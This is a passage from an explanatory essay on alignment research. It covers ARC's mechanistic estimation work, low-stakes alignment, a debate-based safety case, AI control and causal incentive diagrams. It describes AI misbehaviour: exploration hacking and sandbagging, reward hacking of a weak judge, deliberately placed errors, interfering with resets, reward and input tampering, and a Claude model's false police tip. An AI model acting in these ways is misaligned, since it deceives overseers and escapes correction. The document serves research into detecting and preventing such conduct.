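Work on the new target led to a theorem in 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs came from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights.

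Their method estimates the network's mean output without running any inputs through it. It tracks *cumulants*, statistics that begin with the means and covariances of the values in a layer. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution of those values departs from a Gaussian. The cumulants of the inputs are known exactly. At each layer, the algorithm calculates how the weight matrix changes the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the simple function with a polynomial. The mean at the last layer is the estimate. Tracking higher orders takes more compute but reduces the error on wide networks.

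For a network of width n, meaning n values per layer, one run takes on the order of n² operations, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows.

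They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the algorithm started to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the algorithm is often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

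The test on rare events matters more for safety. The researchers changed the last step so that the network returned 1 only if a value exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. Sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. At probabilities a hundred times lower, around one in 570,000, the algorithm's relative error was under 30 percent. It beat all the alternatives they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

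The more precise goal of beating sampling seems to have changed the research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but the plain version's error does not shrink as networks get wider, because the same neuron can appear more than once in a cumulant and such cumulants stay large. The new algorithm treats these cumulants separately. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says its researchers found the necessary details only because they had set out to beat sampling. ARC staff have since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

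### What is still missing

The result shows that estimation without sampling can work, but it doesn't test whether useful explanations of trained networks exist, because random networks have no learned structure to explain. In the principle's terms, the whole network is the random context c, and both θ and π are empty. The Alignment Research Center compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each training step, as particular high-order cumulants become important.

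Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the method gets worse as training makes the weights less random.

A second version of the principle requires an algorithm that finds explanations while running alongside training, using at most a constant multiple of training's computation. If the two use the same amount, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The algorithm probably has to observe training, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. Mike Winer of ARC writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem in which an algorithm must find structure and use it, and that continued failure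 on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

The distribution of real data has to be measured, because analyzing a network's weights cannot reveal, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. Winer thinks this is acceptable because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, as training may have shaped a model. An estimator could learn the input distribution from samples and then analyze the model mechanistically. ARC has spent very little time on the details.

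Other researchers use statistics instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of harmful output for each query in an evaluation set and uses these estimates to forecast the worst case in deployment. If a share p of queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − pⁿ. With p = 0.999 and a thousand queries, that is about 63 percent. The forecast assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones, but that distribution would change for the model waiting for 2032.

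Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of failure. Winer lists several missing ingredients and calls one of them, a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs as good or bad, the most neglected part of the agenda. The detector C stands in for such a function, but a smarter model might fool it. The estimated probability of a flag could then be accurate and close to zero even though the model did something catastrophic.

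ARC's proposed remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Engineers would make the detector, C, strong enough that only a deliberate effort could fool it, and find an explanation of why it normally raises no flags in training. A second detector, A, would return 1 whenever C raised no flag for some other reason. Training would then minimize the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, which would also penalize the model for outputs that looked safe for the wrong reason. But Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and doesn't think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. ARC has mostly deprioritized it. The plan therefore has a precise target for estimating how often a detector fires, but still no definition of the part that would connect this number to actual safety.

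### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's reply

David Matolcsi, the former theorist who became sceptical of the programme, worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. ARC supported the writing of his critique, and its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the critique.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is about *empirical regularities*, facts that a model has picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no explanation inside the network could include all that history. An explanation therefore has to leave some facts unexplained. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can be one of them, the explanation will miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. He saw no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained. If more facts have to be explained, the search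 for explanations could use up its budget on theories that the model doesn't contain. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but not why, and the search would then have to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity.

Matolcsi also gives a version of the three-conditions example in which multiplying the frequencies goes wrong. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Multiplying gives 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. This correlation comes from the people who write prompts, and the model's weights may not contain it. ARC's answer at the time was that an estimate only had to reflect what the model itself "knows", but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't say what that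 meant.

Another objection concerns triggers that nobody can construct. A model might behave well until it sees the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Any distribution people could write down would give those factors an astronomically small probability, so the training signal would be lost in the noise. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges the problem and says that a solution must allow D to include distributions nobody can efficiently sample from, but it doesn't provide such a solution.

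Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and replied that the plan had become much clearer. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about data from an unknown source. Researchers had previously imagined treating the value of a chess queen as a brute fact, which made it hard to say why a model's honesty shouldn't be one too. Now they would have to work out from a chess program's internals how much less often it wins after losing its queen, and their estimate would have to be more accurate than one from playing out games. Christiano also thinks the search no longer has to decide which facts deserve an explanation. A single π, about as large as the network, would describe the network's learned structure, and the estimator would work through unimportant details only when a question required them.

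For real data, Christiano proposes preferring simple facts. "Obama" following "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simplicity would not adopt it as a fact about the data. This is a reasonable way to draw the line, but it is untested, and Christiano admits that combining the two kinds of explanation still raises conceptual problems. He also says that the changes make the agenda more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Those steps are at least easier to test, because when a network is trained on a purely computational task, a failure can't be blamed on brute facts about the world.

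Matolcsi put the chance that the full agenda would succeed at roughly zero. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. If ARC's bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

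## Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

In 2021 Christiano asked what would remain of the alignment problem if no single failure could be catastrophic. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They then care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a *high-stakes* setting, rare failures matter more because a few bad decisions can do unacceptable harm.

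The low-stakes assumption is stronger than it may sound. It requires, for example, that all AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. Under the assumption, if the systems tried, engineers would continue to collect data and retrain them, which would change their behaviour before anything irreversible happened.

### The definition

Suppose an AI receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and responds with outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. Christiano's definition uses three quantities:

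- U[t](y) is the expected utility, meaning how well things are expected to turn out, if the AI outputs y at step t and makes aligned decisions at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs, so it limits how much one decision can matter.
- k is the latency. Engineers can train the AI on everything up to step t before it has to make its decision at step t + k.

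The low-stakes goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O(…) means "at most some constant times".

Ignoring the constant, let ρ = 0.01, k = 10 and T = 10,000. The total gap is then 0.01 × 10 × √10,000 = 10, or 0.001 per decision. After a million decisions, the total gap grows to 100, but the gap per decision falls to 0.0001. So as an AI that meets the goal makes more decisions, its average performance approaches that of an aligned model.

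If everything at stake is worth 100 and one decision can lose all of it, then ρ = 100, and the gap for 10,000 decisions is 100,000. That is a thousand times the total value at stake, so the AI could meet the goal and still destroy everything. The bound is informative only if ρk, roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with that total.

### Where the bound comes from

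Let y\*[t] be the output of an aligned model that is about as capable as the AI. On average, U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y\*[t+1]), because both describe a future in which the AI makes its own decisions up to step t and aligned ones from then on. The AI's *regret* is what it loses compared with making aligned decisions throughout:

Regret = U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]).

Christiano writes these two terms the other way round, which would give a harmful AI a negative regret, but the sum he derives has the right sign:

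Regret = Σ (U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t])), summed from t = 1 to T.

For T = 2, this is U[1](y\*[1]) − U[1](y[1]) + U[2](y\*[2]) − U[2](y[2]). The two middle terms cancel. In a longer series, the same cancellation occurs between each pair of consecutive steps, so only the first and last terms remain.

The sum splits a question about the whole future into questions about single decisions, which researchers can address with a training score. Each term is at most ρ, so the regret can't exceed ρT, or 100 in the first example. Christiano replaces T with √T using a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that learn while they make decisions. If the objective is perfect, k = 1, the loss is convex, and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed, then stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, has a regret of at most order ρ√T. Christiano expects longer latencies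 to work in basically the same way.

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural network losses aren't convex, so for them the argument is only heuristic. Christiano replies that if training can't find the best network, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method would still have to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. A reader objected that this may be the wrong comparison, because without the AI people would rely on human brains or some other system, and those might do better than anything training can find.

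Nobody can compute U[t] either, because the best decision may depend on facts discovered years later. Christiano therefore settles for an AI that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people can know at the time.

If the argument holds, distribution shift stops being a separate problem. When the inputs change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but engineers retrain it on the new inputs and the total harm is small. They don't have to anticipate tricky situations, so the main remaining problem is finding a good objective.

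### How long the latency can be

Retraining only helps if someone has noticed the mistake. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). According to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders in July. It took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

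For example, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day has a k of about 1,000 if engineers give it correct feedback and retrain it every night. If mistakes instead take 60 days to surface, k is about 60,000, and the bound is 60 times weaker.

In this case the harm was small because the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension lowers what Christiano calls ρ, the damage one decision can do, which is the sensible quantity to lower when k turns out to be longer than expected.

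### Why not just say "outer alignment"?

Christiano was already working on finding a good objective, a problem usually called outer alignment. But he wasn't sure that "find a good objective" was a meaningful goal, and he thought a vaguer version of the problem might have led him into two mistakes.

One alternative was to assume that a model generalizes correctly as long as its objective is good. He could then have overlooked how models get from questions people can check to questions they can't, which he considers a core difficulty and which the ELK problem is largely about. The other was to assume that models are "trying" to get a low training loss. He might then have relied on being able to motivate a model to make very long-term predictions, an approach he considers basically a dead end.

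Another advantage of the low-stakes version is that its assumption restricts the situation in which people use the AI, whereas "assume the AI is trying to optimize the true reward" restricts the AI itself. Christiano doesn't know what the second assumption would mean if there were several reasonable ways to extend the reward to a new input. He also worries that people could exploit it by proposing methods that work only because the assumption is unrealistic. The low-stakes assumption is harder to exploit this way, because if a training method itself creates high stakes, the problem no longer meets the definition and the method's designer has to deal with that.

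### Objections

A reader summarizing the idea for the Alignment Newsletter liked it but doubted that it was an especially clean subproblem. Real AI systems are part of the world they act on, and can affect their own training and the people who oversee them. The low-stakes assumption mostly removes this difficulty because it excludes an AI that takes over its training process or directly changes its reward, but it still allows an AI that slowly changes what its designers want.

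Christiano more or less accepted this. He replied that he was making the plausible assumption that the reward really is protected from tampering, rather than pretending that the AI stands outside the world. He also conceded that the definition isn't completely safe from cheating, because U depends partly on the training procedure.

Another reader pointed out that the problem of generalization remains. The model no longer has to handle new situations without help, but the training signal still has to be right in those situations, because somebody has to score the model's decisions there. This seems right, and it explains why low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, things can go very badly even though no single decision matters much.

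A later, more optimistic reviewer wrote that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, and that outer alignment was therefore mostly solved. That seems premature, because the definition requires the AI to do about as well as an equally capable aligned model, even on decisions that people can't evaluate. Pfau says in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that existing methods can't adequately supervise such decisions, even ignoring the possibility of a deceptive AI.

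In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker AI model to judge its solutions. As training went on, the rewards kept rising but the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Frequent retraining can't fix this, since each round pushes the model further towards the wrong target.

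### A safety case built on debate

The most detailed use of Christiano's definition is in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper sets out how a company might argue that a slightly superhuman AI is safe to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated context. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

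In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue about an answer, a human judge decides who won, and the winner gets a reward. The debaters can keep narrowing the dispute until it is simple enough to settle. For example, one AI submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that some function returns the wrong value. They trace the disagreement to a library, and then to which version of the library is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

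Buhl and colleagues imagine a company using the AI for its own AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do work that would take people one or two weeks, and send back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. Questions that involve value judgements are out of scope.

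The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well makes mistakes on at most a small fraction ε′ of questions.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An AI with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

The second claim is hard to establish because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore introduce an imaginary process, M, which would develop every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of debate to a judge. M would be far too large to run. The developer has to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as M, and that those answers are mostly true even when slightly disturbed.

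The third claim relies on Christiano's argument. Debates continue while the AI is in use, and the company keeps retraining it on the results. The finished paper gets a stricter check. A version of the AI trained for this purpose debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues treat every mistake as if a hostile and competent AI had made it. Suppose that sabotaging a research project takes at least 50 bad actions, and that the AI takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.001. It would take about 10 bad actions per run, too few to sabotage the project. But the argument requires that runs can't build on one another, and they list ways this could fail. The AI might interfere with the reset, for instance, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Retraining could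 also make the AI more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions.

They also extend Christiano's bound to an imperfect objective, which gives O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. With ρ = 0.01, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the original term is 10 and the new one is 1 after 10,000 decisions, and both are 100 after a million. From then on, most of the possible loss comes from mistakes that retraining never removes, so a system that runs long enough needs either a very small ε′ or a very small ρ.

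### Exploration guarantees instead of a definition of scheming

Training can reinforce a good strategy only if the AI sometimes tries it. In *exploration hacking*, an AI avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might hold back a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Training would then appear to be finished even though the AI could play better, and the first claim would be false.

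One way to rule this out would be to show that the model isn't "scheming", but Buhl and colleagues consider scheming hard to define. They ask instead for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. This partial definition is useful because it doesn't refer to the model's motives, and finding a single strategy that earns much more reward is enough to refute the guarantee.

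They suggest several ways to look for such strategies. Engineers could freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding much back. They could also take many samples from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward further exploration should find. But nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap. A guarantee would also be much less useful if the reward is wrong, because a model that explores thoroughly will find the judge's weaknesses too.

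This worry now has some empirical support. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that successfully resisted having certain abilities reinforced. They also found that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they know enough about their training.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a separate obstacle to the second claim, the *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters can know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can feasibly find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Let x be the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows x is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims x is prime, divides the numbers up to x into intervals, and claims that none of them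 contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false but would have to factor x to say which interval contains one.

In this protocol, the first debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the second, Bob, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.01, so her reward is very small.

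The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is delicate, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims. Her argument has to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability sδ of being wrong, for some modest number s. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this number ρ, which is unrelated to Christiano's ρ.) An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true has s = 100. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, overturning it would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so s = 4.

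An early version of their main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The guarantee applies to Alice's average over many questions, not to any particular one. Bob's computation also grows by a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

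*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that avoids both limitations. Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she lists as supporting her don't, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those.

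If each claim has s subclaims and there are d levels of them, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/sᵈ. For s = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so a few hundred repetitions will almost certainly expose it. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 970,299 subclaims. Honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better on these problems.

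That is real progress on a problem that was open when Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch. But it covers only stable arguments, and the lower bound suggests that extending it will take new assumptions about human judges. This could matter a lot in practice, because UK AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point, such as an early restatement of the problem that ruins everything after it if it is wrong. Buhl and colleagues note that instability needn't make their protocol unsafe, because it can return no answer. Instability would still make the protocol less useful.

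### Whether judges and training are good enough

All these theorems assume the judge's answers are correct. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. They think getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

Recent evidence on this is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two AIs. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is encouraging but still leaves more than four in ten answers wrong. Accuracy did not improve for people who heard from only one AI. AI judges often did not improve and sometimes did worse, which is a problem for the safety case because it uses an AI to simulate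 the human judges.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, but that no way of reasoning protected them from bias. The samples for each way of reasoning were small. Random errors may not cancel out either. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce what a learner gains from debate.

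In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to criticize solutions, and showed the criticism to the judge. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and didn't fall afterwards. The peak was 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the correct answers. This only worked with a word limit on the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers.

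This was a simple exchange between a solver and a critic, and didn't test the prover-estimator protocol. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train that protocol using small language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Alice barely changed during training, and Bob's estimates never reliably improved. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, but say that their results don't refute the protocol. Their models often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, so it is hard to tell whether the protocol or the models caused the failure. Either way, the first claim of the safety case remains largely untested.

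### Why a low error rate may not be enough

Suppose training guarantees an error rate of at most 0.001. The AI could then make up to 1,000 mistakes over a million questions. If 100 of these questions are critical, such as whether a piece of security code has a flaw, and the 1,000 mistakes fall at random, the expected number of mistakes on critical questions is 0.1. But an AI that recognizes the critical questions could answer all 100 of them wrongly and everything else correctly. Its error rate would be 0.0001, a tenth of the guaranteed maximum.

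Standard learning theory treats the errors a model still makes after training as random. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls where those errors fall. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists this among the main problems for alignment methods, which need to ensure that the remaining errors have no structure that could subvert what people intend. The fourth claim in the safety case addresses the problem by assuming the worst about every mistake, which only works if even 100 mistakes chosen to do harm would be tolerable.

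An AI might also do harm without making any mistakes that a debate would catch. Pfau gives the example of an AI that advises on research over a long period. Each answer is reasonable, but together they steer people away from a promising direction or make it easier to add a backdoor to the code later. His team looked for training methods that would make the AI's choice among equally good answers effectively random, so that it couldn't use that choice for another purpose, but had no finished method. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a related concern, that debaters can behave honestly and still reveal information they shouldn't.

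### When the stakes are high

Two of the four claims fail in a high-stakes setting. The fourth fails by definition, since a few mistakes are enough to cause unacceptable harm, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They still see value in the sketch because early systems under careful restrictions might be low-stakes, and could do the alignment research needed for later ones.

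They also suggest two ways to extend it. One is to generate many possible actions and debate them before choosing one for the AI to take. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth. The other is to search for inputs that would make the model behave badly, using methods originally meant to detect exploration hacking. They are far from confident in either.

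High-stakes alignment has no definition as precise as Christiano's definition of low-stakes alignment. When he proposed that definition, he wrote that he didn't quite know how to formulate the part about catastrophes. Researchers who wanted to run experiments had to choose a stand-in for catastrophe. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research used a language model to continue pieces of fiction and counted a continuation as a failure if it described someone being injured. People can recognize such failures and look for rare cases, although the failures aren't catastrophes.

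They trained a second model to filter out such continuations, then had people search for injuries it missed and trained it on those. Afterwards, people took about twice as long to find a new failure, 44 minutes instead of 20, or 26 instead of 13 with a software tool. Despite this improvement, the result fell far short of the reliability that the title suggests, since a determined person still needed less than an hour. Redwood later added a note to its first announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for somewhat mixed results.

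Redwood then turned to *AI control*, which tries to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned and working against its safeguards. Researchers test control measures by having a team play the hostile AI. These tests don't require a definition of alignment, but researchers still have to say which outcomes count as failures. UK AISI also works on control, but doesn't expect current methods to scale reliably beyond a certain level of capability, because human auditors could no longer keep up.

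In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving expects current safety techniques to fall well short of the reliability that high stakes require. He also sees some reason to expect them all to fail at the same time, for the same basic reasons. If so, combining several safeguards would help much less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

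## Causal definitions of incentives and tampering

In the camera scheme from *My research methodology*, the AI fakes the video because a good-looking video scores well however it was produced. Christiano could predict this from what the AI could affect and how those things affected its score, without knowing how its network worked. *Causal influence diagrams* formalize this kind of reasoning. They show precisely what an agent can gain by influencing some part of the world, but not whether its objective is good.

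The method took shape in 2019, when Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe and which to control (*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*). Designers can use the answers to identify which information and which points of influence need extra protection.

### Reading a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximize, and a chance node is any other relevant variable. An arrow from one node to another usually means that the first can directly affect the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the first variable when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

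In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and the greenness of the grass, so it has an arrow to each in the diagram. Mr Jones sees the forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived, so both have arrows to his decision. His decision has an arrow to the greenness of the grass, which is his utility.

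The diagram doesn't show how strong any of these effects is. A full model adds a function for every node except the decision. Each function calculates its node's value from a random term and the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The agent supplies the function for the decision, called its policy, which picks a decision based on what the agent knows. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected utility.

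### Four kinds of incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define four concepts for models with a single decision:

- A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. The weather has value of information for Mr Jones, but the newspaper's arrival does not.
- A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable behaves. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, although he can't.
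- There is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision.
- There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the agent can influence it and gains or loses utility through that influence.

Response incentives can be good or bad. People want an AI to respond to its shutdown button, but they may not want a university's grade predictor to respond to an applicant's race. Suppose the predictor sees only each applicant's gender and high school. Suppose also that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade, while gender affects none of these. An optimal predictor uses the school, so changing an applicant's race could change the prediction. There is therefore a response incentive on race but not on gender.

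Race has no value of information when the predictor already uses the school as an input, because adding race would not improve its predictions. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, the response incentive disappears, but race becomes useful information. An audit that checked only whether knowing an applicant's race would improve the predictions would therefore pass the unfair version and fail the fair one.

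The instrumental control incentive is the most important of the four for tampering, and the hardest to define. Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. Testing whether the agent would do better with full control of X would only measure value of control.

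In symbols, let U be total utility, o what the agent observes, and d an alternative decision. X_d is the value X would have had under d, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X takes that value while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. This is a *nested counterfactual*, since it puts the result of one hypothetical inside another. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

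E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The graphical test is much simpler. The diagram allows the incentive if some path along the arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node, and rules it out otherwise.

This test is *sound*, which means that when it rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has the incentive. Without such a route, either the decision can't change X or X can't change utility. The test is also *complete*, which means that when it finds a route, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. So no other sound test could rule out more incentives from the diagram alone. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which every variable on the route copies the one before it and all the others are 0. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, but the utility falls to 0 if X takes the value it would have had under decision 0.

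### The recommender that changes its users

*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The user's original opinions have an arrow to a model of those opinions, which the system uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions have arrows to the user's influenced opinions, which are the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. The posts and the influenced opinions have arrows to clicks, the utility node.

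One path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to clicks, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For example, the system might show posts that provoke strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

Suppose the system chooses between a political post, which polarizes the user, and an apolitical one, which doesn't. The user clicks on the political post with probability 0.6 if polarized, but 0.3 with their original opinions. The user clicks on the apolitical post with probability 0.4. The optimal policy shows the political post, for an expected utility of 0.6. If the system still showed that post but the user had the opinions they would have had after the apolitical one, the expected utility would be 0.3. These utilities differ, so the incentive exists in this model.

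The proposed redesign rewards the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Influenced opinions then have no path to utility in the diagram, so the system has no incentive to influence them. In the example, the political post now scores 0.3 and the apolitical one 0.4, so the system shows the apolitical one. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, which is why it recommends things people like.

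The redesign works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the training data come from people whose opinions had been changed by earlier posts, the predictions will include the effect the designers wanted to remove. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, revises the design to count the clicks a user would make after seeing posts that didn't change their preferences. Nobody can observe these clicks, because real users act on their actual preferences. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues, who, under certain assumptions, infer these clicks from gradual shifts in behaviour.

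### Tampering with the reward

The same test can show whether an agent gains by interfering with its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the function that calculates the reward, either directly or by influencing the feedback that trains it. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the function alone but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. The faked video in the SmartVault is also input tampering, and researchers have since built datasets for testing whether a method can detect it.

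Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the current settings of the reward function, so that the agent receives reward R(S_t; Θ_t). In the causal diagram, one path runs from the agent's action through S to R, and another runs through Θ to R. Designers want the agent to earn reward by the first path, but the second allows an incentive to tamper with the reward function's settings.

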